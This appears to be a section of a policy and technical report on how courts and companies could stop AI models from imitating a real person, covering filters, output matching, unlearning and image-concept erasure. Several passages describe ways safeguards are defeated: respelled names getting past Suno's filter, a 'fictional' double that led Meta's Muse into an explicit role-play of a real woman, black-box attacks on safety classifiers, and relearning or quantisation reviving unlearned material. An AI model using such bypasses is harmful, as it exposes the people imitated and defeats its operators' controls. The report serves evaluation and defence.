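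In *name replacement*, software swaps Velling's name for a description before passing the request to the model. The model might then receive "a witty newspaper column on bus lanes", which fits thousands of writers. The protection weakens as the description gets more precise. If it mentions late-night radio, clipped sentences, her favourite phrases and the closing question, the model has most of the information it would have got from her name.

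*Output matching* software converts the finished speech or picture into an embedding, compares it with a stored embedding of Velling, and withholds anything too similar. The check applies regardless of how the request is worded or where the voice came from, so it also covers imitation from a sample. Ostrel can run the same comparison on a clip that a user uploads, before the model uses it. For live speech, the software has to let a few seconds through before it has enough sound to compare. The method is much weaker for prose because authorship verification makes many errors.

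Output matching requires Ostrel to keep a numerical template of Velling's voice so that it can recognise her. She may dislike this, because the template is the sort of biometric data she might otherwise ask the company to erase. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. A sensible order would record her consent and forbid Ostrel to use the template for anything else.

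### False blocks at scale

Output matching also produces false matches. In a hypothetical case where Ostrel generates 2 million spoken clips a day and 200 of them imitate Velling, even a low false match rate could mean many wrongly blocked clips.

| Cut-off | False match rate | Share of imitations caught | Imitations blocked per day | Other clips blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1% | 95% | 190 | about 2,000 |
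| Strict | 0.001% | 70% | 140 | about 20 |

With the loose cut-off, only about 9% of the blocked clips are imitations of Velling. The other 2,000 or so belong to people whose audiobook or answering-machine message stops working for no reason they can see. The strict cut-off blocks almost none of these clips, but it lets through 60 imitations a day.

The strict cut-off looks like a good bargain until other people win similar orders. If Ostrel has to protect 5,000 people, it must compare every clip with 5,000 templates. The chance that an innocent clip matches at least one of them is

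1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5000 ≈ 4.9%

which is about 97,500 clips a day. Ostrel would have to make the cut-off stricter again, and would miss more imitations of everybody.

The calculation wrongly assumes that false matches are independent. A woman whose natural voice resembles Velling's will fail the check nearly every time, while most users never will. If she is losing her speech and relies on Ostrel to speak for her in her own voice, an average false match rate of one in 100,000 doesn't help her. Ostrel would need an appeals process, perhaps one that lets users prove a voice is their own.

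### Suno's name filter

Suno, a Massachusetts company, sells a service that generates songs from written requests. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued it in federal court in Boston. They brought claims under publicity and biometric privacy law, but not copyright law. Much of their case concerns a filter that Suno had publicly described a few weeks earlier.

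In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote that the company had never allowed prompts for specific artists. When a request names one, Suno removes the name and steers the request towards a description of musical characteristics. Shulman also wrote that Suno chose not to use artists' names in the metadata that labels its training recordings, and that it works with outside firms to screen the audio and lyrics users upload.

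Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, allege that Suno often accepted names outright. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* recounts that when someone typed only "jason isbell" into version 5 of the model, it returned an Americana song that the plaintiffs say imitated his clear vocals and country twang. When the filter did block a name, the plaintiffs report that a trivial respelling got past it, as with Taylor Swift, Tom Waits, Bad Bunny and several others. The legal name of the rapper Common, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, went through without respelling.

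The plaintiffs also object to what Suno does when its filter catches an artist's name. Suno used to tell users that it didn't reference specific artists and ask them to change the request. More recently it has told them that it replaced their prompt with "similar styles you might like". For Taylor Swift it suggested pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. The plaintiffs say that when a prompt named the late salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, Suno blocked the name but still produced a salsa song with vocals that imitated his bright, slightly nasal sound.

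A name filter also can't stop users from reusing a voice they have already saved. Paying subscribers can save the voice from a single generated song and use it in later requests without entering a name. The plaintiffs describe a song generated from the name of the country band The Chicks, whose vocals were saved and then used in advertising jingles for Ford and Popeyes.

The plaintiffs' evidence is uneven. Isbell and colleagues describe the likenesses in words, without similarity scores or blind listening tests, and many of their examples would fit a model that had learned only genres. Mavis Staples' name produced gospel soul with handclaps and a warm bass, but a request for gospel soul without her name might do the same. A better test would play listeners an unlabelled mix of songs prompted with her name and songs prompted with only the genre tags. If listeners identified Staples no more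 often in the songs prompted with her name, the name would have added nothing they could recognise.

The "similar styles" message also confirms, as the plaintiffs say, that Suno's system recognises the artist, but a table of names and genres kept outside the model could produce that message. The results from respelled names are harder to explain this way. A respelling of Michael Jackson's name produced songs titled "Glovebox Moonwalk", illustrated with a white glove, so some part of the system recognised Jackson after the filter had missed him. That part could be a language model that writes titles and lyrics, in which case the music generator need not have learned his voice. In another song the chorus repeats "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", so Suno can't have replaced that name with genre tags before it wrote the lyrics.

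Suno rejects the claims. Its spokesperson said the service exists to help people create original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", and the company stands by its protections, including blocks on artists' names, according to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026). Suno's rules forbid using someone else's voice or likeness, and the company checks submissions for similarity to existing recordings and lyrics, according to its *Safety Center*. Because this check compares songs, it would not necessarily stop a new recording of a familiar voice.

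Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reports the arguments Suno made on 3 November when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Suno sees "nothing unlawful" in using a musician's name to describe a sound, and compares a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It argues that the First Amendment protects the use of artists' names as shorthand for genre, and that states can't protect artistic style through publicity law because Congress chose not to protect it. The only argument a tester could check is Suno's claim that users cannot prompt the model with artists' names directly, because the service turns a name such as "Duran Duran" into "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock".

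The plaintiffs say they claim no genre or style, only their names and identities. Their amended complaint, filed on 24 November, brought the number of named plaintiffs to 20. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the next day in light of the new filing (Houghton, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, 2026), so the denial doesn't appear to be a ruling on the merits. Suno launched v6 in September in partnership with Warner and BMG (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026), and the plaintiffs now allege that it still accepts their names. Suno replies that its current models convert names into general musical descriptions.

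The court has not decided whether Suno's songs imitate anyone, whether responding to a typed name can infringe publicity rights, or whether a working filter would cure any infringement. The copyright suit described in Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) will not settle these questions either, because it concerns the copying of songs and whether Suno's output resembles them.

Even a perfect filter might not satisfy the order Isbell wants. He and the other plaintiffs ask the court to bar Suno from capturing, storing or exploiting musicians' voices and identifying attributes without consent. They call the filter "only an end-layer constraint on visible outputs". If they are right that the weights hold those attributes, Suno would still be storing them after it blocked a name.

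### Muse and the "fictional" double

A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This changes the weights but, like a filter, can leave the ability to imitate in place. In *No One Is Like This*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cole (2026) describes how the adult performer Vanniall, with some help, tested how Meta's AI assistant, Muse, handled requests to play a real person. She posed as a fan who wanted to practise meeting her at a convention, and Muse agreed to stay in character as Vanniall.

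Muse refused to play a Vanniall who "shouldn't say no to anything", on the grounds that she was a real person. It also refused to infer from her professional work what she would consent to in private. But it agreed to create a "fictional" version of her that Cole describes as identical to the real one, and with light prompting the role-play became sexually explicit.

One person ran these tests, and they don't give an attack success rate. They do show that Muse's boundary was badly placed. Its refusals were about what the character would agree to, and it did not refuse to play a real woman without her permission. The "fictional" version was the same character, renamed mid-conversation.

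Muse also quoted Vanniall's comments from a *WIRED* article published on 18 October, less than four weeks before Cole's report. It probably found the article by searching the web. If so, retraining Muse without any material about Vanniall would not have kept her remarks out of the conversation, but a filter on search results could have.

### Classifiers under sustained testing

Isbell and Vanniall faced fairly weak safeguards. Some of the best measurements of strong ones come from classifiers that stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that 86% of a large set of machine-written adversarial prompts succeeded against a model without such classifiers, compared with 4.4% against a model with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration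 version. Over 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four completed all eight levels of the challenge.

A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and experts found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of testing. A month later, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated attack that defeated classifiers of this kind with only black-box access. The attack needed a great many requests, and the classifiers flagged a large share of them, so a company that watches for accounts with repeated refusals has a chance of stopping it.

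These results show that a well-funded filter can make an attack slow and expensive, but they probably overstate how well a text filter would protect Velling. Someone seeking a weapon needs long, accurate instructions, which give a classifier plenty to detect, whereas one convincing paragraph is enough to imitate a columnist. It is also harder to distinguish analysing her prose from copying it than to distinguish a chemistry lesson from a recipe for nerve gas.

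Ostrel is better placed with voices, because a clip must sound like Velling to be useful, and output matching measures that resemblance. But researchers have repeatedly shown that slight changes to a recording, which listeners barely notice, can make speaker verification fail. A tester should therefore have people listen to some of the clips that pass.

A filter also has to withstand repeated attempts. If an order allows recognisable imitations in up to 1% of adversarial attempts, and Ostrel's filter only just meets that limit, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Since anyone can save and repost a successful clip, the order should also limit how many users succeed within a set amount of effort, and require Ostrel to suspend accounts that keep trying.

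### The case for filters, and where it ends

Despite these failures, a filter is often the right first remedy. Ostrel can set up a blocklist within hours and a voice matcher within days or weeks, while Velling might wait months for a retrained model. If someone finds a gap in the filter, Ostrel can close it without changing the model. Ostrel can also use one voice matcher to protect Velling across all its speech products, including the next model it builds.

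Filters are also reversible, which matters because early court orders are often provisional. OpenAI is appealing against the Cameo injunction, and an appeal court could narrow Velling's order to exclude parody. Ostrel could then allow parody again by changing a setting, whereas altering or discarding a model would have destroyed something that the final judgment allowed it to keep.

A filter is the only one of Ostrel's technical remedies that directly addresses imitation from a sample, which retraining barely reduced in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a student can still ask what Velling has argued about bus lanes, if the filter can distinguish that question from a request to imitate her.

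All of this depends on Ostrel running the filter. A court can supervise a company that does, but filters won't protect Velling if Ostrel releases the weights for anyone to download. People who run the model on their own computers decide whether to use a filter, and Ostrel can't see their requests or suspend their accounts. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter for sexual images, which users soon switched off. A court can order Ostrel to stop distributing the weights, but it has no practical way to recall the copies others have already made.

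## Unlearning a person in a language model

Filters don't protect Velling if somebody runs Ostrel's model without them, so she has good reason to ask for a change to the weights. Unlearning makes that change by training the finished model a little further, on an objective that penalises what it learned from her. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, timed one run of a simple method at about ten minutes on a language model with a billion weights. Commercial models are far larger, but unlearning still takes little computation compared with training from scratch.

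Ostrel needs a forget set, the material the model should unlearn, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Most of the methods differ in how they use the forget set.

### Making her words less probable

The oldest approach, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, which makes each of Velling's sentences less probable. Used alone, it can severely damage the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) describes a model that, while unlearning the Harry Potter books, continued a passage by repeating "Harry" over and over.

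Engineers therefore add a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. The result, *gradient difference* or GradDiff, minimises

− E_f[ℓ(y | x; θ)] + λ E_r[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

Here x is a request, y is the answer in the training material, and ℓ is the loss on that answer under weights θ. E_f and E_r are averages over the forget set and the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Suppose Ostrel builds the forget set by pairing each of Velling's 900 columns with a request for it, such as "Write a column on bus lanes in the style of Nora Velling". The retain set contains columns by other people, with similar requests, and some factual questions about Velling with correct answers, because her order doesn't forbid facts. Before unlearning, the average loss per token is 2.1 on her columns and 2.3 on the retain set. With λ = 1, the objective is −2.1 + 2.3 = 0.2. After a good run, the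 losses might be 3.5 and 2.35, which gives −1.15. The formula doesn't specify when to stop, however. If training continues until the losses reach 20 and 4, the objective improves to −16, even though the model can no longer write decent English.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a built-in brake. It compares the altered model with a frozen copy of the original:

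L = (2/β) E_f[log(1 + r^β)], where r = p_θ(y | x) / p_original(y | x)

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is a passage's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. If β is 0.1 and training has made each token of a 500-token column 10% less probable, r is 0.9^500 and the multiplier is about 0.01, so further training has almost no effect on that column. Engineers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

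Ostrel would still have to choose the settings. Yang and colleagues found that the training objective moves steadily in one direction during a run, while results on test questions first improve and then get worse, so an engineer can't use the objective to decide when to stop. Finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another model or dataset took another six. If Ostrel's lawyers write that the company "applied NPO", Velling learns very little about the result.

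### Changing how the model represents her

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on these states. It minimises

‖h_θ(x_f) − c‖² + α ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_original(x_r)‖²

The first term moves the hidden states for forget-set text x_f towards a random vector c, which carries no useful information. The second keeps the hidden states for retain-set text x_r unchanged. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead chose c to avoid directions associated with the forgotten topic. They tested this on questions about cyberattacks, using four classes of adversarial prompting. Accuracy on the forgotten material was 13.59% lower than with a method that adjusts hidden states during use without changing the weights.

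*Rank-one concept redirection* (ROCR) makes the model treat one person's name as if it were somebody else's. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, relied on earlier findings about how models recall facts. In the early layers, information about a person collects in the hidden state at the last token of the name, and a part of each layer then adds facts associated with that person. ROCR edits a single matrix W in one of those layers. To redirect the novelist Stephen King to Donald Trump, it takes three steps:

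1. It runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activation k that reaches W at the end of the name.
2. It does much the same with Trump's name to find the hidden state h_Trump, and sets a new output for W: v_new = v_King + (h_Trump − h_King), where v_King is what W used to produce for King.
3. It solves for a change Δ that makes (W + Δ)k close to v_new and leaves W's output for other inputs nearly unchanged. A sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries supplies those other inputs.

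The method needs no further training, and an edit took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for the slowest rival method. After the edit, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel and Queens as the place he grew up.

Ye and colleagues present these answers as a strength because they are fluent and reveal nothing about King. Similar answers about Velling would harm her again, because Ostrel would have replaced an imitation of her with false statements about her life. If Ostrel redirected her name to another columnist, a request for a Velling column might also produce one in his style, and he could sue too. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting names to safer targets, including random noise and a state that triggers a refusal, and these worked nearly as well. A refusal is the obvious choice for a living person. But the edit takes effect at the name, so it may not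 affect a request that describes Velling without naming her.

### Benchmarks of factual knowledge

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped this research. TOFU uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them, make it unlearn 1% to 10% of them, and compare it with a model trained without the forgotten authors. No other text mentions these authors, so the comparison model can't have learned about them elsewhere. RWKU uses 200 famous people whom models already learned about in ordinary training. This is closer to Velling's situation, but it would be expensive to train a comparison model on no text about Stephen King.

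On TOFU, models often still give answers close to the truth after unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), models that had unlearned the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim with GradDiff or NPO still listed Arabic, French and Spanish when asked about translations of her work. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a question described a forgotten author by a combination of attributes instead of by name. With several unlearning methods, the models could still work out who it was, and one model leaked the surname. The examples in both papers were chosen to demonstrate the advantages of a new method, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

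Ye and colleagues measured how much unlearning results depend on the wording of the question. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 well-known people and asks for the same knowledge in different forms. The table shows how far each method reduced the probability that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the correct answer. The last column shows the unwanted reduction for questions about knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

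| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out in characters | Retained knowledge, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% | 3% |

Training a model to refuse direct questions mostly didn't carry over to other formats. The model still picked the right option in a multiple-choice test almost as readily as before, and it lost nearly half its probability of answering correctly about people it was meant to remember. Gradient ascent and NPO carried over better to filling in blanks, but less well to multiple choice, because they had made particular words less probable and a multiple-choice answer is just a letter. ROCR did best throughout, but it still left the correct letter with an average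 probability of 54%, down from 71%. None of these questions used adversarial prompting.

### Knowing about someone and speaking as them

All these tests check whether a model can state facts about a person. Velling's order is about imitation, and a model can lose the facts but keep the style, or the reverse. A good TOFU or RWKU score is therefore weak evidence that Ostrel has complied.

In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested models' ability to speak as someone, although with fictional characters. They fine-tuned models to play 15 characters from film, television and literature, using 100 example exchanges for each. They then tried to make the models unlearn two characters with very distinctive speech: Alvy Singer, the neurotic comedian of *Annie Hall*, and Mater, the tow truck from *Cars*. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 on five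 qualities, including identity, knowledge and personality. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers.

They compared two designs. Both add several small adapters, or "experts", to each layer, along with a component that decides how much each expert contributes. In the standard design the characters share the experts. Zeng and colleagues' own design, RoleMoE, takes the character's identity into account when it chooses experts, and its training penalises overlap between them. Unlearning a character should then affect mainly that character's experts. After unlearning, they also tried prompts designed to bring the forgotten characters back. These are the personality scores on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

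| Method and design | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After prompts to revive the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, standard | 7.50 | 0.00 | 4.33 |
| Gradient ascent, RoleMoE | 7.68 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff, standard | 7.50 | 0.42 | 3.84 |
| GradDiff, RoleMoE | 7.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RMU, standard | 7.50 | 3.60 | 6.14 |
| RMU, RoleMoE | 7.68 | 0.85 | 2.43 |

In the top row, gradient ascent had apparently destroyed the standard model, which scored zero even for the 13 characters it was supposed to keep. Yet the right kind of prompt restored more than half of the forgotten personality. A tester who tried only ordinary requests would have seen nonsense and passed the model.

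RoleMoE performed much better, but a low score can also mean a bad answer. When asked about New York, the RoleMoE version of Alvy Singer replied in part, "It's just nothing, it's nothing... It's a joke." The reply isn't recognisably Alvy, but it is hardly useful.

A more serious difficulty is that the original weights stay frozen in this design, and only the added parts learn and unlearn. The Qwen model scored 7.55 for the two characters' personalities before anyone fine-tuned it to play them, presumably because its original training data discussed both films. Anyone who removed the added parts would have that original model back, including its ability to imitate Alvy Singer. Similarly, if Ostrel's model learned Velling's prose in its original training, unlearning her prose in an adapter would not remove it from the main weights.

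Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tested unlearning on real authors in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to produce, on request, about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to unlearn roughly 130 of the passages. A language model compared the output with the originals for writing style, narrative voice, character, plot and other features. Fine-tuning had pushed the style scores close to their maximum. NPO reduced them substantially, but traces of the style remained.

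The experiment is weaker evidence about imitation than it seems. After fine-tuning, the model largely recited the passages word for word, so its style scores were bound to be high. They would fall once the recitation stopped, even if the model could still write something new in the author's style. The prompts also came from the training material. Because the small model struggled with historical Dutch, it was trained on modern Dutch and English translations made by other language models, so some of the style was probably the translators'.

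A better test for Velling would be blind recognition by her regular readers, using columns on subjects she has never covered.

### Unlearning a way of answering

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of manner. It tries to remove a way of answering that shows up across unrelated questions. The model may still describe that way of answering, as long as instructions to adopt it no longer work. However, the paper's five "personas" are character traits rather than individuals: sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts with confidence), impolite, apathetic and evil.

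They define success as follows. Let E(θ; c, x) be the average strength, from 0 to 1, with which a model with weights θ shows the trait when it receives instruction c and question x. The trait is ε-inaccessible if

E(θ; c, x) ≤ ε for every c that requests the trait and every x that could bring it out

If the trait is "sounds like Nora Velling", this would be a fair definition of what her order requires of the language model. Testing can't confirm that the model meets it, because the possible instructions are endless. A tester can only look for an instruction that makes the model fail.

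A preliminary experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion weights shows why the older methods fall short. After NPO, the model was much worse at reproducing its earlier impolite answers, and a measure of how much of them it could recover fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model remained rude, and its impoliteness score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 on a scale where 0 means the trait dominates and 100 means it is gone. Ostrel could likewise make its model unlearn 900 columns and find that it can still write a convincing new one.

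In the same experiment, gradient ascent and RMU wrecked the model, although their scores of 73.7 and 75.0 seemed far better. Of 250 answers, the judge could assess only 19 after gradient ascent and 3 after RMU.

Li and colleagues' own method, PACE (Persona Contrastive Erasure), compares two answers to the same question. For sycophancy, one instruction tells the model to flatter the user and another tells it to be honest and supportive. Averaged over 400 such pairs, the difference between the hidden states gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that runs from honesty towards flattery. PACE then looks at the hidden state h just before the model begins to answer a request for flattery, and measures how far it lies along v. It compares this with the state h_c that the original model had when the instruction was to be honest:

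L_erase = average of max(0, v·h − v·h_c + m)

If v·h is 5, v·h_c is 1 and the margin m is 1, the penalty is 5. It reaches zero once training has brought v·h down to 0, so there is no reward for pushing further. A second term keeps the rest of the state pointing the same way as in the honest version:

L_anchor = average of 1 − cos(Ph, Ph_c)

P removes the part of the model's internal state that lies along the direction v. Training minimises L_erase + λL_anchor, where λ sets the weight of the anchor term relative to the erasing term. In a sycophancy test on a Gemma model, the full method scored 59.2, compared with 18.3 for the erasing term alone and 14.9 for the anchor alone. Erasing apparently works better when the anchor also trains the model to give an honest answer in place of the sycophantic one.

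On the Llama model, PACE raised the score for sycophancy from 3.6 to 100, for impoliteness from 3.7 to 100, for apathy from 41.2 to 100 and for hallucination from 13.1 to 93.6. NPO nearly matched it on sycophancy and apathy but scored only 8.8 on hallucination. PACE was weaker on other models, reaching 79.6 for sycophancy on a Qwen model and 77.9 on Gemma. It also lowered the Llama model's average on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 65.8, a loss that a company selling the model would notice.

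Li and colleagues then attacked the Llama model. Another language model rewrote each of 50 requests five times, using the earlier replies as a guide, and only the most successful attempt counted. The score for sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 75.5, and for hallucination from 90.5 to 70.5. Impoliteness stayed at 100, apathy at 99 and evil at 91.5. These scores reflect the average strength of each trait, not how often the attacks succeeded. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose from 0.02 to 0.98, which could mean mild flattery in nearly every answer or heavy flattery in a quarter of them. Under an order against imitation, heavy imitation in a quarter of the answers would be much worse than mild imitation in nearly all of them.

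Velling's manner may be harder to isolate than flattery. Ostrel could pair her columns with neutral columns on the same subjects and compute a direction the same way. But many other columnists also tease or write short sentences. If her direction largely overlaps with theirs, erasing it would make the assistant duller for everyone and remove little that is specific to her.

### Prompting, translation and repeated attempts

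Adversarial prompts can recover much more knowledge after some unlearning methods than after others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, using attacks such as rewording, translation and padding the question with irrelevant text. The original model answered 66.5% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. After a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), accuracy was about 30%, but one kind of padding raised it to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of what the model had lost. The other seven methods showed no comparable recovery. However, four of them had also made the model worse at general questions, so some of their resistance may come from general damage to the model.

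Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read the correct answer from the model's hidden states. They found nothing useful after RMU. After ELM, the padding made the answer readable again, so the model had kept the knowledge. ELM had suppressed this knowledge without removing it, even though it changed the model's weights.

Translation seems to be a smaller threat than one might expect, though the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues translated their requests for impoliteness into Chinese, French, Spanish and German, and PACE scored 100 in all four. But rudeness is much the same in any language, while Velling's manner depends on English rhythm and favourite phrases, so a translated column might be recognisable for different reasons. *FAME* (2025) is a multilingual benchmark of invented actors, but it too checks answers to factual questions.

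Repeated sampling takes no skill, and Ostrel's customers do it whenever they press "regenerate". A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same request can give a different answer each time. Many unlearning tests instead check only one answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step. In late 2025, Hadi Reisizadeh and colleagues drew many answers to each question in the usual random way and scored the most revealing one. Nearly all the unlearning methods they tried leaked the forgotten material, including some that had looked successful. Small leak rates add up over repeated attempts, as they do with filters. If 3% of answers leak, a test with one answer per question will usually look clean, but 50 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one leak.

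### Relearning and quantisation

Someone with access to the weights can run stronger tests. One is *relearning*, brief further training that brings back what unlearning seemed to remove. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be inferred from the facts used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that the unlearning method RMU had apparently removed.

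If Ostrel's model behaves the same way, five of Velling's columns could bring back the style of the other 895. This is a guess, because these experiments measured knowledge rather than style, but an auditor with access to the weights could check it. Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's answers may give better protection.

The model's owner can also undo unlearning by accident through *quantisation*, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. People routinely do this to run large models on ordinary computers. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.05 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.413 to 0.409. Both round to 0.40, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

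In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested whether compression restores knowledge that a model has unlearned, using models that had unlearned news articles and books. When the unlearning method included a retain term, which helps preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits. This is partly because the retain term encourages small changes to the weights, which rounding can erase. Larger changes would survive rounding better but do more harm to the model's other abilities. Ostrel might test the full model, find no imitation of Velling, and ship a compressed version to phones that still imitates him. A tester should therefore examine every version that customers use.

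### Damage to other people and to the facts

Unlearning one person often affects people the model associates with them. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, the invented author Jaime Vasquez, who was not one of the people to be forgotten, is a true crime writer in the original model's output. After unlearning with a variant of NPO, his books became "mystery and crime-themed" works. When Zeng and colleagues used RMU on the standard design to remove Alvy Singer and Mater, the model's output changed to have the caveman Fred Flintstone relax after work with a game of croquet. The same drift could cause a model to attribute somebody else's career to Velling's former co-presenter.

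*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) scores the forgotten author, the other invented authors and general knowledge separately. Ostrel should do the same, with Velling's colleagues, her newspaper and rival late-night presenters as the middle group. An average over all topics would hide the damage to topics related to her, because most topics have nothing to do with her.

It is harder to decide what the model should say about Velling herself. A model can meet the formal standard of behaving as if it had never seen her material and still not answer honestly. In *FAME*, a model trained without the forgotten actors gave wrong answers about them, as one would expect if it were guessing. Velling's order doesn't require Ostrel to delete the facts about her along with her style, or to train its assistant to refuse questions about her. If Ostrel deletes the facts, the assistant may invent a career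 for her. If the assistant refuses, it also turns away students and critics with legitimate questions.

The retain set can protect some of these answers. Biographical facts about Velling are easy to keep, since news reports supply them in other people's prose. Her opinions are harder, because they appear mainly in the columns that Ostrel is training the model to forget. Li and colleagues' paired answers suggest a way round this. Ostrel could write a plain summary of each column's argument, then put the original in the forget set and the summary in the retain set, to train the model to keep her arguments but forget her style. If that works, the model will give a student an accurate account of Velling's case for bus lanes in prose that her readers wouldn't mistake for hers.

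## Erasing a face or a voice from a generator

Unlearning Velling's prose does not change the models that draw her face and speak in her voice. Researchers call the equivalent for image generators *concept erasure*. The concept can be a person, an artist's style or nudity. Most published tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, and people famous enough for it to draw well. Their results may not hold for newer models or for less famous people, such as a newspaper columnist.

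### How erasure changes an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model has a *text encoder*, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a *denoiser*, which turns random noise into a picture over about 50 steps. At each step the denoiser predicts which part of the current picture is noise, taking the encoded prompt into account, and the program removes some of it. Training minimises the average of

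‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the training program added to a picture, z_t is the noisy picture at step t, and c is the encoded caption. The denoiser also learns to work with an empty caption. To make a picture fit its prompt closely, the program compares the predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns that difference round for one name. It fine-tunes the denoiser so that its prediction for a prompt c containing the name matches

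ε₀(z_t, t) − η [ε₀(z_t, t, c) − ε₀(z_t, t)]

Here ε₀ is a frozen copy of the original denoiser, the terms without c use an empty prompt, and η sets the strength. Suppose the original predicts 0.5 for some value with an empty prompt and 0.9 with Velling's name. If η is 1, the new target is 0.5 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1, so her name now pushes the picture away from her face. Ostrel wouldn't need any photographs of her, because the frozen copy supplies the targets.

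Closed-form editing skips the training. The denoiser reads the prompt through layers that multiply each encoded word by a matrix W, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates a new W in one go, by minimising

Σ_erase ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ_keep ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

W₀ is the old matrix, and c* is the encoding of a harmless substitute, such as "a woman". The first sum makes the layer treat Velling's name as the substitute, and the second preserves how it treats other words.

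Both methods work on particular words, so an attacker can look for other inputs that still produce the person. STEREO, published in 2025, builds that search into the training. It alternates between erasing the person and looking for an artificial "word" that brings the person back, then runs a final erasure that uses the words it found.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only the text encoder. For each celebrity they used ten prompts that mention the person, and paired each with five "anchor" prompts that don't. A small network learns to tell the encoded celebrity prompts from the encoded anchors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another term keeps the anchors' encodings close to what they were. The method rests on a bound:

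R_person ≤ R_anchor + d/2

R is the probability that a picture shows the person. d runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of encoding. If d is 0.1 and the anchor prompts never produce Velling, prompts that name her will produce her at most 5% of the time. This limit applies to the average over prompts like those in the training set, but an attacker deliberately writes prompts unlike them.

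The text encoder is also easy to replace. Farashah and colleagues trained encoders to suppress nudity in one model, then loaded them into another, FLUX.1-dev, where they still worked without further training. Someone who held the weights could also undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back, because the denoiser is unchanged. So although TEA changes weights, in effect it suppresses the face without removing it.

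### Celebrity tests and pictures without faces

To test TEA on faces, Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each case they generated 250 pictures from plain prompts for the erased people, and 2,500 for 100 celebrities the model was supposed to keep. They then used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which picks the most likely name from a fixed list, to try to identify the person in each picture.

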